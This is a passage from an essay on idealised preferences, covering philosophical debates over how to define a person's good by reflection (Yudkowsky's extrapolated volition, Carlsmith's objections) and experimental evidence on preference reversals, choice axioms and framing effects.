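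Enoch exempts philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value instead of describing it, and Sobel points out that many defenders of idealised desires, Brandt and Railton among them, had that aim. Donald Hubin avoids idealising. He counts only what people actually want for its own sake, and uses information to find the means of getting it. Enoch would ask why those desires should count and others not. Dale Dorsey thinks both sides have missed how different the roles of idealisation can be. On his view, subjectivism does require us to idealise people's attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose. Enoch replied to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* and stood by his own challenge.

 

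Sobel gives a convincing reason to inform Fred, but his reply helps less in choosing among methods that all inform him. Making tasters equally hungry for each flavour doesn't settle how hungry they should be. If Fred prefers chocolate when he is starving and sorbet after a big lunch, both tests are fair and give him an accurate taste. A calm Fred and an agitated Fred may likewise both know exactly what a marriage would be like. Changing the order of the flavours works because his tastes stay the same throughout the test. Where an experience permanently changes his tastes, different orders give different results, and there may be no undistorted result to compare them with.

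### The method Fred endorses now

Even if no outside standard favours calm over agitation, Fred may prefer calm himself. Yudkowsky's clauses about the person Fred wishes he were and about extrapolating him as he wishes both rely on such preferences. The dynamic would first determine whether Fred wants a certain desire to count, and then what he wants overall.

This can make the result more definite. In Yudkowsky's example, someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were a nicer person. He admits that it can also make the result less definite, since uncertainty about what sort of person to be may spread to "hundreds or millions of other decisions".

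People are often torn about methods too. Suppose Fred trusts his long walks on Monday and his friends' arguments on Tuesday. He needs a method for choosing between methods, and he may be just as torn about that. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting rule to vote on one, using the best rule.

A person's views about methods can also be definite but seem plainly mistaken. A man might trust only the book he was brought up on and arrange never to read another. His method soon reaches a stable result, but an ideal adviser theorist would want him to have more information first. Informing him would overrule his standards with ours, but leaving him uninformed may let his good rest on a falsehood that he would reject as soon as he recognised it.

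It is also unclear why Fred's wishes about his wishes should overrule his other wishes. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Harriet has a sadistic desire for a colleague to suffer, and wishes she didn't. Nearly everyone would side with the wish, but both are desires, and we may favour the wish because cruelty is bad. A gay man from a strict church may wish he didn't desire men, and few people would now leave his desire for men out of his volition. Sobel's article mentions a similar argument by Michael Smith, who held that theories in Hume's tradition give no reason to prefer second-order desires to whichever desire is stronger.

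In Yudkowsky's case of Fred and Steve, Fred hopes to outgrow his hatred, and that hope would deepen over the years. His moral beliefs also condemn the killing. This makes it more reasonable to leave the killing out of his idealised preferences. But the churchgoer's wish might also deepen over the years and fit his other beliefs just as well.

A wish for consistency raises the same question. Fred may want his preferences to be consistent, but he wants many other things too, and it is not obvious why he should give up any of them to satisfy this one. Carlsmith suspects more can be said in favour of consistency, but he doesn't attempt it.

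His last objection is that relying on Fred's present endorsement leaves no room for Fred to be wrong about methods. Suppose Fred endorses a way of balancing principles against judgements, then learns that it would lead him to stop caring about his parents. He could accept this, but he would more likely start to doubt the method. His doubt seems quite reasonable, but it means that his endorsement was provisional, and that we need to know what he would think of the method after more reflection.

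### The method he would endorse afterwards

Asking which method an idealised Fred would choose is circular, because his choice may depend on how we idealise him, which is what we were trying to settle.

One way to live with the circle is to look for a self-endorsing method, which is one that Fred would approve of after going through it. Suppose that six methods would affect his views about methods like this:

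| Method Fred goes through | Method he favours afterwards |
|---|---|
| Writing alone in a notebook | Arguing with friends |
| Arguing with friends | Arguing with friends |
| A silent retreat | A silent retreat |
| Brainwashing by a cult | Brainwashing by the cult |
| Reading novels | Reading history |
| Reading history | Reading novels |

Self-endorsement rules out the notebook, the novels and the history, but three methods pass, and one of them is brainwashing. Carlsmith explains why passing is so easy. If the cult turns Fred into someone who cares only about making paperclips, he will want whatever leads to paperclips, including the brainwashing that made him a paperclip maker. He can therefore endorse it sincerely. If each of twenty methods had even a 30% chance of leading Fred to endorse it in this way, we should expect about six to pass.

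Yudkowsky's clause about extrapolating people as they wish requires more than self-endorsement, because he starts from a particular method. He wrote that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", so the programmers first build a satisfactory dynamic and then use it to find out which dynamic people would prefer. If we start Fred with his notebook, he moves on to arguing with his friends, stays with that method, and never ends up in the cult. This is an improvement, but the result now depends heavily on the starting method. If we start him with the retreat, he ends with the retreat, and if we start him with novels, he alternates between novels and history forever.

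Yudkowsky didn't mind if there were several possible end points, as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live. He accepted that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window might affect which one they reached. That attitude is sensible for someone who has to build something, but less so for someone who wants to define Fred's good.

We might instead check each step as Fred takes it. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of him thinking for a thousand years. No copy takes a step of reasoning unless another ten copies would endorse it after thinking about that step alone for a thousand years. He then asks why not use a hundred copies, or a billion years, or a further set of copies to check the checkers. Any check involves further steps of reasoning, and those might be mistaken too if nobody checks them.

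In ordinary life we can stop checking when we run out of time, because we only need a decision better than the one we would have made otherwise. But a definition of Fred's good has no deadline. Perhaps extra copies and years would eventually stop changing the answer, but we would still have to choose which procedure to extend.

### A procedure already under way

Fred's own standards could most plausibly pick the method if he is already following a definite procedure for working out what he wants, and we only have to finish it. Someone who has learned long division is committed to answers to sums they have never tried. They may be unable to state the rules, and they sometimes make mistakes, but we can tell their mistakes from their correct steps. Fred has habits of this kind too. He asks himself what he would think if he weren't so angry, rings his sister before big decisions, and distrusts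 any plan he makes at two in the morning. In any fully specified situation, there is presumably a fact about what he would do next. He may be unsure what he wants in the same way he is unsure of the thousandth digit of pi, which has a definite value he hasn't worked out.

Yudkowsky's essay fits this picture. He describes his own efforts to decide what to care about as "chipping away at the question", and he wants extrapolation to continue that work. The picture explains how Fred can be wrong about what he wants even if there is no independent truth about value. It also answers the complaint that philosophers impose their favourite methods on Fred, because the method is his own.

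The comparison with division is weakest for slips. We can recognise a slip in division because the right answer doesn't depend on what the pupil writes. We have no separate record of Fred's procedure to check him against. If he would weigh his parents against his career one way after a good breakfast and another way with a hangover, someone has to decide which is his procedure and which is a slip. Carlsmith imagines asking a man in this position which situation best represents his plan for working out his values. The man's answer may also depend on the weather, his breakfast and the order in which he has read his books. So there can be many answers even if there is a definite fact about what he would do in each situation.

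Some people may be much more settled than this. If Fred would give the same answer whatever he had eaten for breakfast, and would resolve his doubts about methods the same way whenever they arose, we could reasonably say that he had a procedure and that it gave one result. Carlsmith allows that this may be true of some people, or even of everyone, but nobody can establish it just by thinking about what "volition" means.

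### Choices that create values

Carlsmith thinks that people create some of their values by choosing, and that reflection cannot discover these values beforehand. Suppose that Fred should do whatever he would do with full information, and that he now has full information. To work out what he should do, he has to work out what he would do in his present situation. But he would try to do what he should, which returns him to his first question. The theory doesn't determine what he should choose, so he will keep going in this circle until he makes a choice.

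Yudkowsky came close to the same conclusion. He thought it "quite unlikely" that there was a grand unifying theory of what to care about for people to discover, and expected that they would have to get the answer "the hard way, by making the decision". If each extrapolated Fred answered every question by consulting a further extrapolated Fred, none would ever answer.

On this view, Fred would not have to accept the result even if all the methods agreed. One of Carlsmith's friends was distressed to think that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend is free to reject that self and the process that led to it, because what he would become under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he has to decide how to respond to it.

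A choice made without a standard may be arbitrary, like picking one of two identical haystacks. Carlsmith admits that he has no worked-out reply to this worry, but notes that someone picking between haystacks is indifferent, whereas Fred is not indifferent between his parents and his career. A reader of Carlsmith's essay was less worried, and argued that everyone's instincts and desires are arbitrary to begin with and are all that anyone has to work from. The same reader found it odd to call such choices infallible, since nobody would say that about their taste in food, and at some point the word "correct" stops applying.

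Fred may still have only one result. If he would choose his parents over his career in every version of his reflection, the result is unique, even though he creates it by choosing. But if he chose his career in a tenth of the versions, we could no longer assume that those Freds had made a mistake, because they might have had the same facts, made no errors and decided differently. How often that would happen depends on how consistently people resolve conflicts between things they want, which psychologists and economists can observe, at least in ordinary people.

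## Preference reversals and what people do when shown their inconsistencies

People often rank two options one way when they choose between them and the other way when they put a price on each. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published the classic demonstration in 1971. One of their pairs of bets looked like this:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average value |
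|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of winning $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of winning $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

The students first chose between the bets in each pair. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Many chose the safe bet but set a higher price on the long shot, which is a preference reversal. Of 173 students, 127 did this with every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. Carelessness can't explain the pattern, because it would produce errors in both directions, and 144 students never made the opposite reversal.

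A preference reversal can cost a person money. Suppose Fred prefers the safe bet to the long shot, but values the safe bet at $3.80 and the long shot at $5.50, and will buy or sell at those prices. A trader sells him the long shot for $5.50, lets him swap it for the safe bet, and buys the safe bet back for $3.80. Fred now has no bet and is $1.70 poorer.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) traced about two thirds of reversals to people overpricing the long shot, and only about a tenth to circular preferences. When people name a price, they seem to start from the prize, which is also in dollars, and allow too little for the small chance of winning it.

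The economists David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) designed experiments to discredit the finding as applied to economics. They listed possible explanations, such as trivial stakes, confused participants, and suspicion of psychologists, and tried to rule them out. When participants received a flat fee, they put a higher price on the long shot in 56% of the cases where they chose the safe bet. When their earnings depended on their answers, they did so in 70% of those cases.

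### Made by the question or found with practice

Slovic concluded that people often have no ranking of such options until someone asks for one, and that they then construct it from whatever the question draws their attention to. A request for a price draws attention to the $16, while a request to choose draws attention to the chance of winning. On this view, neither order is Fred's real preference, because he didn't have one before he was asked.

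Plott came to a very different view in his discovered preference hypothesis (1996), which is that people do have consistent preferences, but these "only become known to the individual with thought and experience". The quotation is from a later paper he co-wrote, as quoted in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020). On this view, people's first answers are impulsive, and reversals should fade as they practise and see the consequences.

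Preference reversals fade in some experiments. Chu and Chu (1990) traded against their participants much as the trader did against Fred, and most of them stopped reversing after a few losses. Cox and Grether (1996) had people value bets in repeated auctions, and after five rounds their bids mostly agreed with their choices. But Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) found that the kind of market experience mattered, and that some kinds created new inconsistencies. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003) found that people's bids drifted towards the prices they had seen in earlier rounds, so people who become consistent in a market may partly be copying its prices.

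Repeating choices reduces inconsistency less without a market than with one. Benjamin and colleagues review experiments in which people face the same risky choices several times. With repetition, people's choices usually move closer to the standard theory of rational choice, though substantial violations remain, and in some experiments the choices improve only if people see how the gambles turn out. When Breig and Feldman let people revise some of their earlier choices, an index of consistency rose from 0.676 to 0.761, about a quarter of the way to its maximum of 1.

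People who construct their preferences can also learn to construct them consistently, so the dispute isn't settled just because reversals fade. A better test is whether different kinds of practice lead the same person to the same ranking. The auction results suggest that they sometimes don't, although few experiments were designed to test this.

### Arguments for and against an axiom

Market practice punishes an inconsistency without explaining it. One can instead show people the inconsistency and ask what they think of it. The best-known case is a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In each choice, someone draws one of a hundred tickets, and the prizes are in millions of dollars:

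| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them a millionaire for certain, but prefer D to C. If you cover the last column, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. The sure-thing principle is the axiom that your choice should not depend on prizes that are the same whichever gamble you choose. It therefore allows you to prefer A and C, or B and D, but not A and D.

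Leonard Savage had built this principle into his own theory of rational choice, but he broke it when Allais questioned him in Paris in 1952. On reflection he switched from D to C. He wrote that he had "corrected an error", in a passage quoted at the start of *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022). Allais thought Savage's original choices were perfectly reasonable.

Slovic and Tversky (1974) tested whether other people would follow Savage. Participants made such choices, read an argument for the answer they had not given, and chose again, and most violations persisted. In another experiment, participants read arguments for both sides before choosing. Benjamin and colleagues note that these participants rated the argument against the axiom as more compelling, yet most of them chose as the axiom requires in the Allais problem.

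Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, point out that Slovic and Tversky had only 29 participants, who chose between hypothetical gambles. In 2024 Humphrey and Kruse repeated the test with 147 people and real money. At first, 60 of them violated the principle. These 60 read Savage's argument for it, and 32 of them switched to following it. The other 87 read Allais's argument against it, and 33 of them stopped following it. Although 65 people switched, the number of violations barely changed, from 60 to 61. The initial violations were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and its opposite, for which nobody has a good argument, but afterwards 50 of the 61 followed Allais's pattern.

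People in this experiment clearly did reflect, since so many changed their choices, but the argument they read strongly influenced their final choices. Each person read only the argument against their first choice. That seems not to have mattered much, because in a follow-up by Kruse, people who read both arguments were just as likely to switch.

Failure to understand the axiom doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either. Benjamin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Eli (2017) taught people the axiom, a rule based on Allais's argument, and a rule that contradicted both. Among those who understood all three, the largest group chose as Allais would.

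### Letting a rule choose

An experimenter who argues for an axiom may persuade people who only want to please. Nielsen and Rehbeck therefore asked people which axioms they wanted before showing them any gambles, and later confronted them with conflicts between their own answers. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, considered six axioms:

- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if you choose p from p, q and r, choose p when only p and q are on offer. (This is a rule for one person's choices, related to Arrow's condition of the same name.)
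- *Dominance*: if p gives at least as good a chance as q of reaching every amount of money, choose p.
- *Transitivity*: the rule against circles, which Fred's job preferences broke.
- *Independence*: if you choose p over q, choose a mixture of p with some other gamble over the same mixture of q with that gamble.
- *Branch independence*: if two gambles share a part, replacing that part in both of them shouldn't change your choice.
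- *Consistency*: if you choose p over q once, choose p whenever the same choice comes up.

Each axiom had a control rule that gave the opposite instruction. The control for transitivity was to choose r over p if you chose p over q and q over r. Six meaningless rules were mixed in to make it less noticeable that each axiom was paired with its opposite. Coloured circles stood for the gambles, and participants knew only that the prizes ranged from $0 to $30. They had to look at each rule for at least 30 seconds.

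They then decided whether to let the rule choose for them. They were paid for one decision drawn at random from the whole experiment, so this one could affect their earnings. If the draw picked transitivity, a participant would make two choices. The rule would then make the third choice, the one implied by the first two, if the participant had accepted the rule. Otherwise the participant would make it. So anyone who thought a rule might sometimes give them the worse gamble had a reason to turn it down. Participants earned about $14 on average, including $7 for turning up.

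About 85% of participants wanted choices made for them according to each axiom, compared with about 10% for its opposite. They then made 33 choices between gambles, many designed to provoke violations. Participants broke an axiom 30% of the time if they had wanted it and 24% of the time if they had not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Finally, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had chosen and their own choices. They could change their choices, give up the rule, do both, or do nothing. In 468 conflicts with the real axioms, they changed their choices to fit the axiom 47% of the time, gave up the axiom 13% of the time, and left the inconsistency as it was 37% of the time. In the remaining 3%, they did something else, such as making a change that didn't remove the inconsistency.

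| Axiom | Wanted the axiom | Wanted its opposite | Changed choices to fit the axiom | Gave up the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 12% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Dominance | 90% | 9% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 11% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 83% | 14% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 15% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Consistency | 85% | 5% | 79% | 0% | 13% |

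Nielsen and Rehbeck call a choice a mistake if the person would not stand by it after understanding the axiom and what it implies. By that standard, nearly half of the violations were mistaken choices, and in another 13% of cases the mistake was choosing the axiom.

The third or so that people left alone are harder to interpret. One of the dominance questions, listed in the online appendix, offered these gambles:

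- 80% chance of $11, 19% chance of $2, 1% chance of $1
- 61% chance of $11, 18% chance of $10.25, 21% chance of $1

The top gamble is at least as likely as the bottom one to pay any given amount or more, but the bottom one looks attractive at a glance because two of its three prizes are good. Nielsen and Rehbeck report that 48 people who wanted to follow the dominance rule chose the bottom gamble. When they saw the conflict, 26 changed nothing, 11 gave up the rule, and only 10 switched to the better gamble. It is hard to believe that many of them had thought it over and wanted a lower chance of more money. More likely, they didn't understand the explanation or didn't want to bother.

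As with Fred's job offers, people can often restore consistency in more than one way. Someone might choose a 40% chance of $6 over a 20% chance of $10, but take the $10 gamble when a 20% chance of $7, plainly worse than the $10 gamble, is also on offer. They could become consistent by changing either choice, so the 78% figure for irrelevant alternatives doesn't show which gamble people ended up preferring.

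### How hard the procedure pushes

Participants may have changed their choices partly because the experiment invited them to. The control axioms give some idea of how much. People who had chosen a control axiom and then broken it changed their choices to fit it 20% of the time, compared with 47% for the real axioms. Hardly anyone can have wanted, on reflection, to follow the opposite of dominance, so most of that 20% probably reflects confusion or a habit of following any rule they had chosen.

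The push looks stronger in an online follow-up with 500 people, which tested only independence. Three quarters of them wanted to follow the axiom and one quarter wanted to follow its opposite. Each group changed its choices to fit its rule in 31% of conflicts. Nielsen and Rehbeck also gave these participants a test of reflective thinking, in which the obvious answers are wrong. When independence conflicted with their choices, participants with above-average scores did not favour the axiom. They changed their choices 27% of the time and gave up the axiom 30% of the time, compared with 36% and 17% for those with below-average scores.

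The laboratory instructions may also have nudged people. They gave an example of a bad rule and then an example of a good one, commenting on the good one that "Many people would find this to be a desirable rule." The good rule was not one of the six axioms, but it is closely related to independence.

The experiment also made consistency less likely because doing nothing took no effort and participants got tired. In a version where participants had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, they left 33% of conflicts with a given axiom unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. When Nielsen and Rehbeck asked participants whether they would pay $1 to have their reconsidered choices count, 46% were willing to for at least one axiom.

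Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data. They compared each axiom with its own opposite, and corrected for some people and some axioms contributing many more conflicts than others. People changed their choices to fit the axiom reliably more often than to fit its opposite for only two axioms, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. Bayle and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence that people regard violations of the other four as mistakes.

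That conclusion is convincing for independence, where the larger online sample also shows no difference and Slovic and Tversky had already found that violations persist. It is much less convincing for consistency, where people changed their choices in 79% of conflicts. The reanalysis found no reliable difference there largely because few participants had chosen the opposite rule, which left only seven conflicts for comparison. Bayle and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and suggest that people correct violations of simple axioms but often can't see violations of those involving mixtures of gambles, which fits the dominance example.

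They also ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. In it, 78% wanted to follow the axiom, but 51% wanted to follow its opposite. When people had broken a rule they wanted to follow, they changed their choices to fit it in an average of 21% of cases for the axiom and 7% for its opposite. The same calculation for the original laboratory data gives 71% and 17%. The axiom kept its advantage over its opposite, but the online participants did not correct most of their violations by changing their choices.

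### Mistakes and deliberate violations

Herweg and colleagues suspected that the absurd control rules had made the real axioms look better than they otherwise would, and that plain lists of probabilities hid the reasons someone might have for breaking them. They dropped the controls, called the axioms "choice assistants", and laid out the gambles so that participants could see what each would pay in the same circumstances. One pair looked like this:

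| Gamble | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| L2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles have a 20% chance of paying €30, but L1 has a 42% chance of paying €9 and L2 only a 38% chance, so L1 is better by dominance. But if the last column comes up, someone who chose L1 gets nothing and knows that L2 would have paid €30. A person who hates such regret may prefer L2 and see nothing wrong with that preference.

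The experiment took place in Bonn in 2022, and its main part had 237 participants. Participants reviewed all their own choices about an axiom at once, whether or not they had broken it. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up wanting to follow the axiom and obeying it, and as deliberate if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. They left other patterns unclassified. Of the violations they classified, about 70% were deliberate and 30% were mistakes.

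This looks like the reverse of the 2022 result, but much of the difference comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck only examined conflicts for people who had wanted the axiom at the start. When Herweg and colleagues restrict their own data in the same way, the deliberate share falls by about 30 percentage points for every axiom:

| Axiom | Wanted it at the start | Deliberate share, everyone | Deliberate share, only those who wanted it at the start |
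|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 83% | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 68% | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 54% | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 40% | 91% | 63% |

There are good reasons not to ignore people who reject an axiom from the outset, but some of those labelled "deliberate" violators may not have broken it deliberately. People can turn down a choice assistant without rejecting its advice. As Nielsen and Rehbeck note about their own design, someone who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway gains little by handing over the choice. A person who turned down the assistant, broke the axiom without noticing, and then clicked through the review without changing anything would count as a deliberate violator. Herweg and colleagues reply that changes of mind about the axiom were more common among deliberate violators (29%) than among people who had made mistakes (3%). This shows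 that many of them were paying attention, but the other 71% had not changed their minds.

The results are less dramatic when counted by participant rather than by violation. More than half of the participants fit no clear category. About 11% never broke an axiom, another 11% did so only by mistake, and 23% did so only deliberately.

An earlier version of the paper, by Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024), reports the same experiment and presents it as a question of whether people who break the axioms would rather delegate their choices to someone rational. Many of them apparently would not.

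To check whether the layout explained their result, Herweg and colleagues showed another 112 people the same gambles as plain lists of prizes and chances. None of them violated dominance, whereas 52% of the main group had done so at least once. For the other three axioms, most of the violations the researchers could classify were still deliberate.

### Reconsidering on two occasions

These experiments show whether people become consistent, but not whether they would become consistent in the same way if they repeated the process. Benjamin and colleagues came closest to testing this. They asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, and 237 of them repeated the whole process two to four weeks later.

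The students saw the same investments described in several ways, but no axioms. For example, one description might give two 50% chances in a row and another a single 25% chance. If a student chose differently, the computer showed both choices on one screen and asked whether that made sense. The student could then change one choice, change both, or keep them. As a check, the computer also asked the same question about a quarter of the pairs on which the student had been consistent. Students changed their choices in 46% of the inconsistent pairs and only 2% of the consistent ones, so the question alone didn't make them change their minds.

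Among students who attended both sessions, inconsistencies fell from 22% of possible cases to 8%. Circular preferences fell from 38% to 5%. Some of the improvement disappeared between sessions, but the students still began the second more consistent than they had begun the first. The share of students with no inconsistencies rose from 4% at the start to 34% by the end.

One kind of inconsistency did not decline, with a rate of about 14% at both the beginning and the end. It concerned whether a safe investment that the student had already passed up should affect a later choice. Some students may simply have thought that it should. (This exception has a different name in the paper's introduction than in its results section, but the figures clearly belong to the kind described here.)

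Agreement between the two sessions improved far less than consistency did. Students' initial choices matched across sessions 68% of the time, and their reconsidered choices matched 72% of the time. Most students faced different sums of money in the second session, which would lower agreement, but among those who faced the same sums, agreement rose only from 73% to 78%. Benjamin and colleagues take the increase as evidence that students were moving towards the same preferences each time. The increase is statistically reliable, but even with identical sums, students who had removed most of their inconsistencies still chose differently more than a fifth of the time. Some of those differences will come from near-ties, where the choice hardly matters.

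The students' explanations don't settle whether they had discovered their preferences or constructed them. Asked why they had changed a choice, 46% said they had made a mistake the first time, as Plott would expect. Another 38% said that answering all the questions had made them change what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues interpret this second answer as better understanding of a preference that was already there, but it fits Slovic's view that preferences are constructed equally well. Students who refused to put circular preferences in order most often said they didn't know what they preferred.

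### The rational agent underneath

Many economists treat such experiments as a way to purify preferences, by removing people's errors to find out what they really want. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016) that this pictures a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. The shell distorts the agent's wishes, and the economist tries to recover them. But nobody has explained what mental process would give the inner agent consistent preferences.

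Infante and his co-authors give the example of Fred, who takes cake in a cafeteria when the cake is at the front of the counter, and fruit when the fruit is. An economist may say that the display has interfered with his real preference. They imagine someone with Fred's feelings and unlimited powers of attention, reasoning and self-control. That person might still want cake more when it is right in front of him. He would have made no error of logic and overlooked no fact, so there would be no mistake to correct.

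The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that one can speak of purified preferences without believing in an inner agent. In a passage that Benjamin and colleagues quote, he describes them as "an account, which the agent can affirm or dispute", of what matters most to an actual person. Fred could still affirm one account on Monday and a different one on Tuesday. Hausman also accepts that purified preferences are of little use if nobody can learn about them from what people do, and Benjamin and colleagues offer their procedure as one way to learn about them.

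A defender of purification can also point out that people may supply the standard of error themselves. Savage worked out that his choices broke a principle he accepted, and he changed one of them without an economist telling him that his inner agent preferred C. Similarly, participants who want transitivity to choose for them, and then correct their circular choices, are applying their own rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck take no position on what causes mistakes, so they don't need an inner agent either. Sugden, writing later with Dietrich and Staras, accepted that Savage had reasoned his way to his new preference, but denied that this entitles anyone else to identify and correct people's errors for them.

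The objection is therefore strongest against economists who work out a person's "true" preferences from a model and never ask the person. It has less force against experiments in which people revise their own choices, but it still applies to how one describes the result. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants said that the gambles where they had broken the rule were the ones that had "troubled me most to choose", and that they had changed all of those choices to follow the rule. Someone that unsure may have had no preference to uncover, and may have used the rule to make up their mind.

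## Framing and order effects under careful thought

Someone who is unsure what they want may also rely on how another person has described the options. A framing effect occurs when people's preference between options changes with the description, even though the actions, outcomes and probabilities are the same. In a preference reversal, people do two different tasks, choosing and pricing, whereas in a framing effect only the wording changes.

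The best-known example is a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts, and there are two programmes to choose from. Some people read about lives saved and others about lives lost:

| Programme | Lives saved | Lives lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 200 people will be saved | 400 people will die |
| Risky | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die |

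*Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) reports that about 70% of the original participants chose the safe programme when they read about lives saved, but only about 20% did when they read about lives lost. Either choice is reasonable, since both programmes save 200 people on average and caution is a matter of taste. But a person with a settled taste for caution should choose the safe programme under both descriptions.

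Tversky and Kahneman attribute the effect to the wording, which changes what people compare the outcomes with. People who read "saved" compare them with everyone dying, so they see gains, and people tend to play safe with gains. People who read "die" compare the same outcomes with everyone living, so they see losses, and people will often gamble to avoid a loss.

### Information hidden in the wording

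A change of preference is a framing effect only if both descriptions give the same information, and it can be hard to make sure that they do. In *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) use a problem from earlier research in which people vote for one of two candidates. The candidates' policies are the same in both versions, but each version presents a different candidate as the status quo. LeBoeuf and Shafir admit that this isn't a pure case of framing. A voter who distrusts change could have a good reason to switch candidates.

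David Mandel raised a similar doubt about the disease problem in 2014. People may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will die. On that reading, the safe programme is better under the first description than under the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, reply that people should then respond to each wording the same way regardless of when they see it. In their experiment, people who had already answered a problem with one wording gave less typical answers to the other. This reply is fairly good but not decisive, because people could also overlook a real difference in meaning if they want to be consistent.

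The usual wording is also uneven, since it gives both possible results of the risky programme but doesn't mention the 400 people the safe one fails to save. DeKay and Dou (2024) trace part of the framing effect to such mismatches in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*. DeKay repeated the experiment in 2026 with 1,697 people who closely matched the US population. The 477 who chose between complete descriptions still showed a framing effect, so missing information seems to explain only part of the original result.

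### How well the effect has held up

The disease problem's framing effect has held up in replication, although it is smaller than it first appeared. In 2014, the Many Labs project ran the problem in 36 laboratories with more than 6,000 people, and Gaines puts the effect there at 53% to 67% of its original size. FORRT's *Framing Effect*, a teaching page from a group that promotes open research, describes framing effects as among the most replicable in psychology.

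Gaines himself failed to reproduce the result. In autumn 2020 he asked 1,000 Americans to imagine being in charge of their state's coronavirus policy, expecting that the pandemic would make them take the choice seriously. The share choosing the safe option differed by only about 5 percentage points between the two descriptions, which could easily be chance. If real stakes had stopped framing from affecting people's choices, that would support the hope that careful thought leads to a single answer.

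Other evidence doesn't support that interpretation. Gaines compares his result with 11 others from the same year, most of which showed effects at least as large as the one in Many Labs. In his own sample, the gap was larger, at about 20 points, among people who knew someone who had died of the virus, though there were too few of them to be sure. He also accepts that his wording made it easier to see that the options were equal on average, because it repeated the total of 600 in the lives-saved version.

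### Thinking harder about one description

LeBoeuf and Shafir tested whether framing effects come from careless reading and disappear when people think, using 365 Princeton students and seven framing problems. A questionnaire measured each student's need for cognition, which is how much a person seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking. The researchers also asked half of the students to explain their choices.

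In the disease problem, 28% of students chose the risky programme when they read about lives saved, compared with 68% when they read about lives lost. The other six problems also produced clear framing effects. Students who enjoyed thinking were no less susceptible than the others, and neither were those who had to give reasons. The only statistically reliable difference between groups was in the choice between surgery and radiation for cancer, where the wording clearly affected only the students who had to justify their choice.

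Some earlier experiments had suggested that careful thought could reduce framing effects. Smith and Levin (1996) found no reliable framing effect among people with a high need for cognition, but their study had fewer participants. Sieck and Yates (1997) found that justifying a choice weakened the effect if people first spent 50 minutes thinking about the problem. Even then, an 18-point gap remained in the disease problem, and LeBoeuf and Shafir suggest that such a long delay may have partly distracted people from the original wording. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* reports that later research on thinking style found mostly small effects.

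These results make sense if people reason from the description they are given without rephrasing it. A student who reads that 400 people will die can think for a long time about how terrible that is without restating it as 200 survivors. The extra thought gives the student better reasons for the choice the wording already made attractive.

### Seeing both descriptions

A person who sees both descriptions of a problem is more likely to notice the framing effect. In LeBoeuf and Shafir's second study, 292 students answered two problems under both descriptions, with other tasks in between. In the disease problem, which students answered twice about 50 minutes apart, 79% of those with a high need for cognition gave the same answer both times, compared with 65% of the others. In the candidate problem, the figures were 68% and 56%.

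Enjoying thought made people more consistent, but it didn't change how much the wording influenced their first answer. In the whole group, 25% of those who first read about lives saved chose the risky programme, compared with 57% of those who first read about lives lost. Many of the consistent students must therefore have been repeating an answer that depended on which description they read first.

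LeBoeuf and Shafir's figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Overall, 72% of students were consistent in the disease problem. About 21% switched in the direction that the wording encouraged, and about 7% switched in the opposite direction. Suppose these shares were the same whichever description came first. Then the consistent students would divide like this:

| First description | Safe both times | Risky both times | Share of consistent students who chose risky |
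|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 54% | 18% | 25% |
| Lives lost | 36% | 36% | 50% |

On this estimate, students who first saw the outcomes described as lives lost were twice as likely to settle on the risky programme as those who first saw them described as lives saved. Someone checking only for consistency would have found nothing wrong with either group.

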